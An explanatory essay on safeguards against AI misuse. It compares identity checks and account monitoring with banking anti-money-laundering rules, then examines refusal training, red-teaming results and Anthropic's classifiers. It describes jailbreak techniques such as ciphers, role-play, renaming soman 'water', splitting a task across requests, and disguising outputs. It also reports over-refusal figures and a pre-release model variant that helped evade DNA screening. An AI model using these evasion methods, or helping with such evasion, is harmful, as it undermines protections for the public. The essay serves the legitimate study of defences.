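# Account-level and model-level safeguards for dangerous AI capabilities

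## The two kinds of safeguard and the comparison with banking

Companies that sell access to large AI models use two kinds of safeguard to try to keep certain help from people who would do serious damage with it. An account-level safeguard depends on who the customer is or what the account has done. The company may check the customer's identity, monitor the account over time, hold the customer to a contract, report a suspected crime, or close the account. A model-level safeguard depends on the content of a request or an answer, regardless of who sent the request. It can be a trained refusal, which is a model's learned tendency to decline certain requests, or a content classifier, which is a separate model that scores requests or answers and blocks those it rates as dangerous.

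Banks have used account-level safeguards for decades. Anti-money-laundering (AML) rules require banks and some other firms to identify their customers, monitor them and report suspicious activity. Several proposals for AI borrow from this system, so the banks' record is evidence about what such measures can achieve.

Both kinds of safeguard depend on the model running on servers where the company can enforce them. Anyone who downloads or steals the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, has no account for the company to suspend. They can also remove the refusals with a little further training, as Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind note in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025).

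### Dangerous capabilities and dual-use requests

A dangerous capability is an ability of a model that could give serious help to someone causing large-scale harm. Each company sets its own threshold for what counts. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, compares the published policies of twelve developers. Help with biological weapons and help with cyberattacks are among the most common concerns. OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry is typical. A model reaches it if it can give a novice with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 would have given. Anthropic's definition also depends on how much the model adds to what a person with modest training, such as an undergraduate science degree, could already do. Under such definitions, patient guidance through the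 hard steps counts for much more than a fact available in any library.

Many requests touching these abilities are dual-use, meaning that a defender or scientist and an attacker could word them identically. Suppose a hospital hires a security tester to attack its patient-records server and report what breaks. The tester asks a model to write an exploit, code that takes advantage of a flaw, for the software on that server. A criminal who plans to lock the hospital's records and demand a ransom needs the same exploit and can type the same request. The criminal can also falsely claim to have written permission. Refusing both of them keeps the exploit from the criminal but may also leave the flaw unfixed for the next attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives a milder example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", and acknowledges that restrictions have created friction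 for people working in good faith.

### One request, from sign-up to account closure

What a company can do about the exploit request depends on what it has to go on. Shah and colleagues list six inputs for detecting misuse. Three are text from the exchange itself: the prompt, the model's draft answer and the conversation so far. Model-level safeguards work from these. The user's past conversations, other users' conversations and background information about the user are the material of account-level safeguards. (Shah and colleagues themselves draw the line by where a safeguard runs, so they group classifiers with access controls. Sorting by information puts a classifier next to the refusals, since both judge text.)

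Sign-up is an account-level safeguard, but it typically gives the company only an email address, a means of payment and a network address. These details don't let the company tell a tester from a criminal.

**The identity check**, also account-level, is part of what banks call customer due diligence or know-your-customer (KYC), which means checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes how an individual shows a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, while an organisation adds its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic applies the check only to "a few use cases". OpenAI asks more of customers who want its more permissive models for security work, through a trusted-access program that relaxes model-level safeguards for those who pass extra vetting. An ID check can confirm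 a customer's name but reveals little about their purpose, and a criminal may pass it with a genuine passport.

**The contract** is also an account-level safeguard. According to *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the help page for OpenAI's program, customers are responsible for staying within the approved scope and must agree to a policy against cyber abuse, which covers dual-use activity with malicious intent. OpenAI learns only what the customer has declared, but the agreement gives it grounds to act later if the customer breaks the terms.

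**The model's own refusal** is the first model-level step. Developers train the model on examples of harmful requests declined and ordinary ones answered, or on pairs of answers with the better one labeled. When it responds to a request, the model has only the text of the conversation, so it has no basis for treating the tester and the criminal differently if they write the same thing. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse.

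**The content classifier** is also model-level. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025), written with the UK AI Security Institute, describes a hypothetical developer that uses two. An input classifier screens every request before the model answers, and an output classifier then examines the request and answer together. Each blocks what it scores as harmful and logs the incident. In the real deployment described in Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), a detection may just add instructions that steer the answer, and the company stops the response entirely only in a narrow set of cases.

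**The stored log** is an account-level safeguard even though it holds text, because it links each exchange to everything else the account has done. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, since June 9, 2026 the company has kept prompts and outputs of its most capable models for 30 days, including for many business customers whose data it previously did not keep. Anthropic says it does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests. One jailbreaking method, for instance, is to reword the same prompt in hundreds of small ways until one version works.

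**Later review** is account-level and draws on that history. Anthropic uses automated summaries of single interactions, then analyses the summaries together for patterns among interactions that look harmless individually. Human reviewers can open a conversation only through a controlled process, for instance after an automated flag. This review may distinguish the two people in the example. Over three weeks, the tester's account might show one client's systems, a written report and some patches. The criminal's might show the same exploit aimed at a string of unrelated organisations, followed by a draft ransom note.

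**Account closure** comes last. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that suspends an account that keeps sending suspicious requests, then warns the user, then bans the account, and has a human review the worst cases and report them to the authorities. A ban does little if the user can open a new account in five minutes, so Clymer and colleagues would test bans together with identity checks. A separate team would try to get round the checks, and the time this takes would count towards the total effort an attacker needs.

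### Two errors and who pays for them

At each of these steps, the company can wrongly flag a legitimate user or request (a false positive) or let a harmful one through (a false negative).

False positives harm honest customers, and the severity depends on the kind of safeguard. A tester whose answer is wrongly blocked loses some time and may have to reword the request, while a wrongly closed account can stop a whole team's work until someone reads the appeal. *TRACK* (2026), a paper on detecting laundering in bank data, describes the same burden in banking, where legitimate customers may face needless investigation or restrictions on their service. False positives also cost the company money in lost business and reviewers' wages.

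False negatives mostly harm outsiders, such as the hospital and its patients, who have no contract with the AI company. Under ordinary commercial incentives, a company will therefore feel the effects of false positives sooner than those of false negatives, although fear of scandal or a lawsuit pushes the other way. The company also cannot simply tighten every safeguard. Shah and colleagues explain that catching a larger share of misuse tends to mean more flags on benign requests, slower answers or higher running costs. The severity of this tradeoff also depends on the base rate, which is the share of all accounts or requests that are harmful.

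### The anti-money-laundering chain

The American system began with the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), a reform proposal from FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, describes how the duties grew. A 1992 law let the Treasury set minimum standards for anti-money-laundering programs: internal controls, a compliance officer, staff training and independent audits. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made these programs mandatory and added requirements to identify customers. Today the program rules also cover casinos, insurers, securities dealers and dealers in jewels, among others.

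The international standard comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989. The steps below follow the Recommendations it adopted in 2012 and has since updated (FATF, 2012). Over 180 countries have endorsed the standards.

The chain starts with customer due diligence. A bank may not keep anonymous accounts. It must verify the customer's identity from reliable, independent documents and find out what the customer wants the account for. If the customer is a company, the bank must also identify the beneficial owner, the person who ultimately owns or controls it. This requirement exists because people often use shell companies, which have no real business, to hide their ownership.

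The bank then monitors transactions for as long as the relationship lasts, comparing what passes through the account with what it knows of the customer's business and risk. A corner shop that starts moving millions abroad should stand out. The bank keeps transaction records for at least five years, in enough detail to reconstruct individual payments.

When a bank suspects that money comes from crime or is related to terrorism, the law must require it to report promptly to a government office called a financial intelligence unit. In the United States, this report is called a suspicious activity report, or SAR. FATF also requires the law to protect the bank from liability for mistaken reports made in good faith, and to forbid it to tell the customer about the report. Neither condition has an obvious parallel in an AI company's terms of service.

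A bank that cannot complete due diligence must decline the customer or end the relationship, and should consider filing a report. Suspicion alone does not require a bank to close an account under this rule.

The last step in the chain is penalties for both launderers and banks. Laundering is itself a crime, and the state can confiscate the proceeds. A bank that neglects its duties also faces sanctions, so it bears part of the consequences of its false negatives.

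| Step at an AI company | Kind | Nearest step at a bank |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up and identity check | Account-level | Customer due diligence |
| Contract | Account-level | Stated purpose of the account |
| Trained refusal | Model-level | None |
| Content classifier | Model-level | Blocking payments to people under sanctions |
| Stored log | Account-level | Transaction records |
| Later review | Account-level | Transaction monitoring and suspicion reports |
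| Account closure | Account-level | Account closure |
| No general equivalent | | Penalties on a bank that neglects its duties |

The comparison with banking does not hold in the middle of the table. Banks do block some payments immediately, but they do so because a name is on a sanctions list, so even that is a judgement about a person. The banking record can therefore inform expectations about vetting, monitoring, reporting and account closure, but it is of almost no use for predicting how refusals and classifiers will perform.

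### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The comparison holds for ambiguity and evasion. A payment to a supplier can look the same on a statement as a payment to a front company, much as the two exploit requests look the same on a screen. Evaders in both fields also split up their activity. When American banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, customers spread their money over several days or banks, and a later law made the splitting itself a crime. Attackers similarly divide a harmful task for an AI model into many requests that each seem innocent.

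Intermediaries cause a similar problem. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI can see less directly who is making a request, and why, when it arrives through another firm's platform. Banks faced this problem long ago. FATF lets a bank rely on a third party's identity checks, but the bank remains responsible for them.

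Shah and colleagues suggest that AI developers copy parts of the banks' know-your-customer (KYC) procedure when granting dual-use access, by checking government ID, searching terrorist lists and news reports, and reviewing the user's past queries. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes identity checks on customers who rent large amounts of computing power to train AI, and justifies them by KYC's "success in finance". The proposal assumes this success, though how well KYC has worked is an empirical question.

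The first difference is in the information available. A bank sees mostly names, amounts and dates, while an AI company can read the whole conversation, including what the customer asked for, what they got and often why. AI monitoring therefore appears to start with much better information, though some of the largest customers are now removing part of that advantage. Firms in regulated industries objected to the 30-day log, and Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced an alternative in which the data can stay in the customer's own cloud storage. Automated systems still scan it, but the flags can go to the customer's staff with no review by Anthropic employees. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that OpenAI had announced its own system for monitoring without retention a month earlier.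 Such arrangements work much better against a stolen password or a rogue employee than against a dishonest customer, whose own staff may receive the warnings.

Misuse of AI also differs from money laundering in its timing. Laundering follows a crime, because there must be proceeds to launder. (Terrorist financing is the exception, since the money may move before the attack.) A bank that spots a launderer two years late can still help the police trace the funds, which is partly why banks keep records for five years. AI misuse comes before the harm, and closing an account does not take back an exploit or laboratory protocol the model has already supplied. Late review still has some use against an attacker who runs a long campaign through one account, since the company can cut it off halfway. Against a single well-chosen question, it can do little beyond helping investigators, so prevention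 depends on the identity check, the refusal and the classifier.

Anti-money-laundering (AML) duties legally bind every covered firm, whereas AI developers began publishing safety policies voluntarily in September 2023. Some American states have since legislated, but the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws of California, New York and Illinois as dealing with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, says the measures that passed were the modest ones that mirror industry practice. California does require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, so a company that includes customer vetting in its framework must carry it out, but including it remains largely the company's choice. Someone whom one AI developer turns away can therefore look for another with looser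 vetting, whereas banks all follow much the same rules.

The last difference is how much harm a single miss can do. When FinCEN consulted on an earlier version of its reform, several respondents wanted it to confirm that an "effective" program need not stop all financial crime. That is a sensible request for banks, since one launderer who slips through adds little to a very large flow of illicit money. Clymer and colleagues also tolerate some misses by AI safeguards, as long as expected harm stays below a set threshold, given how much time an attacker needs to get past the safeguards. But they consider a lone novice with less than $30,000 who is attempting large-scale harm, and if one success could kill thousands of people, the threshold allows very few misses. The banks' tolerance for error is a more reasonable guide for fraud and routine hacking, which do far less damage per case.

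## Refusals trained into the model

Developers first train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. This stage does not teach the model to refuse requests. Given a request for an exploit, it produces a likely continuation of the text, which may well be an exploit. Developers then train the model to refuse such requests.

### From a written policy to a habit

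Trained refusals begin with a policy on what help the model should withhold. The hypothetical developer that Clymer and colleagues describe writes a constitution, a document of principles that rules out any response that might aid large-scale harm by a given route. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released in September, outlines a real policy. In biology, OpenAI trains the model to withhold help with high-risk work common in developing biological weapons, and with dual-use research on dangerous agents. In security, it wants to prevent misuse while allowing defensive work, and this policy is harder to write because so many requests are dual-use.

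The developer then turns the policy into training examples. It collects requests that the policy allows and requests that it prohibits, and specialists or a grading model assess possible answers against the policy. OpenAI takes its biology examples from real user traffic, invented conversations and mixtures of the two, which it builds around threat scenarios. The developer also needs harmless requests that sound alarming, such as a student's question about how a toxin affects nerves, because without them the model could learn to refuse based on vocabulary alone.

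Next, the developer fine-tunes the model by continuing its training on the marked examples, which adjusts its weights to make the approved answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to many requests, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

The scores determine how cautious the model becomes. Suppose a useful answer to an honest request earns 1 point, a refusal earns 0, and a useful answer to a harmful request loses 10. If a share p of the people who send a certain request mean harm, answering it earns an average of (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p points. Answering therefore beats refusing only if p is below 1/11, or about 9%. With a penalty of 100 points, the limit drops to about 1%. If useful answers earned nothing, refusing everything would be the best policy. Real training involves no explicit value of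 p, but the grades push the model towards some cut-off of this kind.

A model can sometimes give partial help instead of refusing outright. OpenAI scores whether the model's answer and any actions it takes stay within policy, so a model can pass by explaining a flaw in general terms and suggesting a patch while leaving out the exploit. Actions count because many models now work as agents, using tools to carry out tasks. Since GPT-5.5, OpenAI's security training has also included simulated working environments, where the model can fail by doing something harmful even if it writes nothing objectionable.

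Before release, and usually for as long as the model is in service, the developer pays a group of people, called a red team, to act as attackers and try to get past these safeguards. In the method of Clymer and colleagues, each member works through a set of harmful requests, and a grader scores every response from 0, for no help at all, to 1, for as much help as the same model would give without safeguards. This produces a curve of requests fulfilled against hours spent. The developer then adds successful attacks to the training data, every 24 hours in their example.

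OpenAI also uses other AI models as attackers. It keeps some of them out of training, so that half of the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests come from an attacker the model was not trained against. Otherwise, a high score might mean only that the model had memorised the attacks.

### A tendency that works from unverified text

This training adjusts the model's weights so that it will probably refuse requests that resemble those it was trained to refuse. It doesn't add a line of code that checks for exploits and stops them, as a bank's software stops a payment to a listed name. The model can therefore refuse a request on one occasion and answer it on another, and a change of wording can greatly alter the probability of refusal. The developer can't confirm that the model has learned the policy by reading the weights, and can only test it on requests that someone thought to include.

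Training also has to determine how the model responds to people such as the hospital's security tester, when their word is the only evidence of who they are. A developer could train the model to help anyone who mentions written permission. That claim would be evidence of honesty as long as honest people made it more often than criminals did, but anyone can type it, and criminals would start doing so once it worked.

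Evidence of bad intent is more useful, because people rarely gain by falsely claiming to have it. OpenAI tests Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals the user's intent but the conversation as a whole does, and reports significant gains over earlier models. This helps with careless or distressed users, but not with careful criminals who never mention their motive.

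*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the problems of AI risk into tame ones, which have clear boundaries and criteria for success, and wicked ones, which are open-ended and ambiguous. It classes training models to refuse as tame and validating know-your-customer information as wicked. Classing refusal training as tame seems right for requests that no honest person would send, because a developer can count the failures and train them away. It seems wrong for a request for an exploit, which an honest person might send, because the model has to guess about a customer it cannot check. Refusal training then faces the same difficulty as validating customer information.

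OpenAI has partly addressed this by training Astra with a second, stricter boundary, which it can switch on for accounts it assesses as higher risk. In security work, the stricter boundary rules out most of the dual-use help that the standard one allows. The model still judges text, but the account's history now determines how strictly it does so. OpenAI must already have a reason to distrust the account, and a new account has little history to assess.

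### What a refusal does without knowing the customer

Relying only on the text of a conversation has advantages. A refusal applies to every user from the day the model goes on sale, including those who reach it through another company's product. It requires no proof of identity and no stored conversations, so it avoids the objections that business customers made to Anthropic's 30-day log. It also takes effect before the model has provided any of the requested help.

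Trained refusals also apply when an account is stolen. Someone who steals a hospital employee's password passes the identity check and inherits a clean history, but the model still refuses whatever it would have refused the employee. If the account has extra permissions, the thief gets those too, though they are limited. When OpenAI tested Astra with Daybreak Blue, its relaxed access for vetted defenders, on a broad set of arbitrary cyber requests, the model fully completed only 3.5% of them.

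### How long safeguards hold against experts

The longest public record of attacks on these safeguards comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose staff pose as attackers by agreement with the companies. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 systems, though AISI may not have tested the safeguards of all of them. In every system whose safeguards it tested, AISI found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests. The answers AISI extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

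The effort required to bypass safeguards had risen sharply, however. AISI compared two leading systems released six months apart, using requests about biological misuse. Bypassing the earlier system's safeguards took 10 minutes, using a publicly known weakness. The later system required a new attack and more than seven hours of expert work, about 40 times as much effort. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

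AISI attributes this progress to several layers that companies added, including better safety training, real-time monitoring and faster repair of known jailbreaks, so refusals alone don't explain it. Biology is also one of the most heavily defended subjects, and AISI often found the same system much easier to jailbreak on other kinds of request. It got some forbidden answers just by asking. Basic, publicly available attacks still worked on some recent systems.

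AISI found that more capable models are not reliably harder to fool. It compared models' scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, with the success rate of attacks people devised in a public competition. Capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much work a company puts into them. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so hours of expert labour may become a less useful measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak.

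International reviews have reached similar conclusions. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), on technical safeguards, was chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio with advice from a panel drawn from 30 countries. According to an Australian government summary, *Second key update*, it found that safeguards against misuse had improved but were still fragile against sophisticated attacks and complex tasks. heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news article on the full report that followed, also describes safeguards as improving but still possible to get around.

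Models from late 2026 score much better on their developers' tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's set of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests with the classifiers switched off, so these figures measure the model's own refusals more directly than AISI's do. The size of the gain is less certain, because OpenAI's fixed jailbreak sets consist of prompts that attacker models wrote to defeat earlier GPT models. An earlier model's low score is therefore partly a result of the test's design.

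An average over single attempts also understates the risk, because an attacker can try again. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security testing company Gray Swan, gives the chance that safeguards break within one attempt. In November 2026, the chance for chemical weapons was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, which also had a 6.2% chance for biological weapons. If every attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ, where q is the chance of success in one. An attacker would then have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 50 attempts at 1.4%, or about 12 attempts at 5.7%.

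Real attempts aren't independent, because a request that fails once will often fail again, which helps the developer, while a patient attacker learns from each failure. OpenAI therefore also runs a harder test, in which an attacker model converses with the model being tested and adjusts its approach to the replies. If the attacker gets n attempts, the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all of them. Astra did better on this test than earlier models, against attackers quite different from those in its training.

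How many jailbreaks a search finds also depends on who runs it. Four private firms tested Astra's full set of safeguards before release, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own automated searches, which had access to the model's private reasoning and the internal safety policies, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits. One part of that effort used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100, a widely used AI chip, just to run the model under attack. OpenAI says it then added mitigations.

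It also concedes that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and aims to make them slow and difficult to find. That goal is reasonable against the lone novice whom Clymer and colleagues consider. But seven hours of expert work is a much smaller obstacle to a criminal group that employs experts. Once the group has a universal jailbreak, it can use it on every request until the developer notices.

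### Honest requests refused

A developer can raise nearly all of these scores by making the model refuse more, so they mean little without the matching figures for honest users. OpenAI publishes some of those figures for biology. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, separately tested Astra with its safeguards in place, counting both outright blocks and answers that avoided the substance of the question.

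| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: severe biology requests handled safely | 94.3% | 99.8% |
| OpenAI: dual-use biology requests handled safely | 91.1% | 97.0% |
| OpenAI: benign biology requests not refused | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| SecureBio: harmful requests refused | 66.2% | 82.9% |
| SecureBio: benign requests allowed | 99% | 95.3% |

Wrongful refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2% on OpenAI's test, which the company calls a slight regression, and from 1% to 4.7% on SecureBio's. But GPT-5.5, an earlier model, refused 8.3% of the benign requests in OpenAI's test and also did worse than Astra on the harmful ones, so better training can reduce both kinds of error.

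Small differences in such tables are not very reliable. Bao's (鲍) Chinese news report *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力* gives scores from the system card for GPT-6 Sol, a smaller model that OpenAI released to ChatGPT users in October. Those scores include 95.4% on severe requests and 94.5% on dual-use ones for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Astra card a month earlier gave the same model 94.3% and 91.1%. OpenAI warns that its test sets, graders and model versions change over time, and here such changes moved the dual-use score by more than three points. They could easily account for a one-point rise in wrongful refusals. SecureBio's independent test found a larger change in the same direction, which makes it likelier that Astra really is the more restrictive model.

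The dual-use row counts safe handling as a success no matter who sent the request, so the score goes up even when a vaccine researcher asks a question and gets a polite deflection. The benign row doesn't capture this loss either, because it covers only requests that the testers considered plainly harmless. The over-refusal figures therefore mostly leave out the people most likely to suffer from over-refusal, those with legitimate reasons to ask for sensitive help.

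Security testing gives a better idea of what honest users lose. OpenAI measured how often Astra completed tasks that defenders need, such as creating a proof-of-concept exploit, a harmless demonstration that a flaw is real. Astra completed 2.4% of the exploit tasks under ordinary access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For cyber red-teaming, where a defender simulates an attack, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%. These tests included the classifiers, so they don't isolate the effect of the model's own refusals. But they show that Astra could do most of these tasks and that the safeguards usually stopped it from doing them for ordinary customers, including honest testers without special access.

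This was mostly deliberate. Before the launch, OpenAI wrote that it expected more friction than it ultimately wanted, and that its checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI chose to refuse security testers and criminals alike by default, and to let testers apply for access.

### Harmful projects in harmless pieces

Even a model that judged every request perfectly could help with a crime. Suppose the criminal who wants to attack the hospital never asks for an exploit, but asks in one conversation what an error message means, in another how some published code works, and in a third for a short script of the kind trainees write for homework. Honest administrators ask for such things every week. In the scoring scheme above, p is close to zero for each request, so the model answers, and a grader who saw only that conversation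 would mark the answer correct.

More refusal training can't fix this without making the model refuse the administrators as well. The harm comes from combining the pieces, and no single conversation contains them all. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes users who combine individually permissible steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, so the company assesses cyber risk at the level of a whole operation. It has begun carrying safety signals from one conversation to another and giving its monitors access to more of high-risk users' activity. These measures depend on knowing that the same person sent all the pieces, which a user can hide by spreading them over several accounts or several companies' models.

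To divide a project into innocent parts, an attacker must understand it well enough to identify them, and must then combine the answers and notice when one is wrong. OpenAI relies on this difficulty in biology. It expects a novice to need repeated, tailored help with failed steps, so it is less worried about a single answer getting past one layer of defence. Safeguards have many more chances to detect misuse over months of laboratory work than in a single question.

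That argument is fairly convincing for novices, who are the main concern at OpenAI's High threshold in biology. It is weaker for security, where skilled attackers are common and a model may help by saving them time on work they already understand. Splitting a task therefore works best for the people who need the least help. They gain less from each answer than a novice would, but they are more likely to complete the attack.

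### What further training does to a refusal

Refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, with no separate protection, so any later training can disturb them. Rewarding a model for finishing long tasks may make it less likely to refuse, even if none of the training examples is harmful. The same can happen when a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data. AISI warns that such services may introduce weaknesses that are difficult to fix. If a model's weights can be downloaded, anyone can remove its refusals cheaply.

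One response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing certain material from the data used in the first stage of training. A model that lacks the knowledge can't provide it, however users prompt it. In October 2026, AISI reported that this method was effective and selective in open-weight protein models, but that the effect might not last if someone later fine-tuned the model.

Refusals can also disappear during a company's own development of its models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a case from this autumn, in a test that asks a model to help get past the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. With the biology classifiers switched off, earlier pre-release models had refused every request in the test, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1%. In some of the other cases, it replaced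 the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then kept helping with the evasion. SecureBio notes that this reduces the direct risk, but that the advice could still apply to a dangerous sequence.

SecureBio had received the model on October 26 and reported its preliminary findings on October 30. On November 6, eleven days before the public release, OpenAI supplied updated variants, and the one with the classifiers off refused every request in the test. The quick repair and the outside testing are encouraging. It is less encouraging that an early version of the model almost never refused, when its predecessor had seemed to refuse every time, and that only a test with the classifiers off exposed this. An ordinary user would have noticed nothing, because the classifiers blocked all of the requests in every variant with production safeguards. SecureBio still wants developers to maintain refusals,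 because an attacker may get past the classifiers and a company may turn them off for trusted customers.

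## Classifiers that screen each exchange

A content classifier scores each exchange between a user and the main model by how likely it is to be harmful. If the score exceeds a threshold set by the company, the company's software intervenes.

### From written rules to a score

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds such a classifier. Anthropic starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the kinds of content to block and to allow. For chemical weapons, blocked content includes how to acquire and purify restricted chemicals, while allowed content includes high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals. Listing allowed content keeps the classifier from treating everything related to the subject as dangerous.

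A model with no safety training then writes requests in all these categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. To get more examples, Anthropic translates and paraphrases these and rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also has a model invent new attacks, and adds ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors. To cover a new threat, the company can edit the rules and generate new examples without waiting for cases of real misuse.

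The 2025 system used two classifiers trained on this material. The input classifier scored the request. The output classifier scored the answer as the model wrote it, estimating at each token (a word or piece of a word) the probability that the whole answer would be harmful. The system stopped the answer if this estimate exceeded the threshold. During testing, a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, and one tester's apparently complete jailbreak depended on that error. The software that acts on the scores therefore needs testing as much as the classifiers do.

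### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold catches more harmful exchanges but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, then looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. Under one limit, refusals could rise by no more than 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations.

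In principle, the best threshold, like the cut-off for refusals, depends on how bad each kind of error is. If blocking a harmless exchange does damage B and missing a harmful one does damage M, blocking is worthwhile when the probability of harm exceeds B/(B + M). If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful block, the threshold is about 0.1%, and about 999 in 1,000 of the exchanges right at that threshold would be harmless.

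Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless and calls them a safety margin. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the margin also helps protect against some jailbreaks, because a weak jailbreak may get the model to answer requests in the margin but not the dangerous ones.

The loss from a wrongful block, B, also depends on what the software does after the classifier flags an exchange. It can stop the answer, log the exchange so that someone can investigate accounts that are flagged repeatedly, or pass the request to a weaker model (fallback routing). If the weaker model's answer spares an honest user four-fifths of the loss, B falls to a fifth, and the best threshold falls roughly in proportion. Fallback routing therefore lets a company set a stricter threshold without annoying its customers more, provided the weaker model can't give serious help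 with the same attack.

### Anthropic's classifiers since 2025

Anthropic tested its first prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for finding security flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated, and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A grading model compared the answers with those of a model without safeguards. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours trying to find jailbreaks (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). No jailbreak produced answers to all ten questions with even half the detail of the unguarded model's answers. But the prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

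On a sample of the testers' prompts, the classifiers reduced harmful answers more than refusal training did. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers about 16% of the time, and refusal training lowered this to about 14%. Adding the input classifier lowered it to 2%, and using both classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The 16% figure is low partly because testers had reworded many questions until they were nearly harmless.

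Sharma and colleagues then built a version that used less compute and covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. It cut the success rate of a set of automated jailbreak attacks from 86% to 4.4%. However, the system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attack was the earlier prototype, which covered more subjects. When the team applied the improved method to that wider range, the resulting system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

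Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports on a week-long public demo in February 2025, in which 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody succeeded in the first five days. Then four participants got all eight answers, one of them using a jailbreak that Anthropic judged universal. Successful methods included ciphers, role-play and replacing the name of the nerve agent soman with "water". The participants had an advantage over real attackers because an automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In May, Anthropic (2025) offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated system.

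*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how attackers got around the two-classifier design. Some scattered pieces of a forbidden question through a computer program and told the model to assemble and answer it. Others had the model disguise its answer, for instance by calling chemical reagents "food flavorings", which looked harmless to an output classifier that never saw the request. Anthropic responded with an exchange classifier, which reads the request and answer together. It caught more attacks but cost 50% more to run.

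To reduce computation, the classifiers run in two stages. The first uses little computation to screen every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it works). The model produces these numbers anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. It passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, where the system combined the scores from both classifiers.

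The table below compares the four systems on weapons questions. A serious break is a jailbreak that got the system to answer more than five of the eight test questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attack attempts | Serious breaks | Real traffic refused | Computing cost (previous system = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% | 100 |
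| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage classifier | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe plus classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The clearest gain is the reduction in extra compute. If the previous system added close to the 23.7% that Sharma and colleagues measured, the new one adds less than 1%. The drop in refusals is smaller than in Anthropic's own comparison of 0.05% with 0.38%, because the previous system had already reached 0.073% and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

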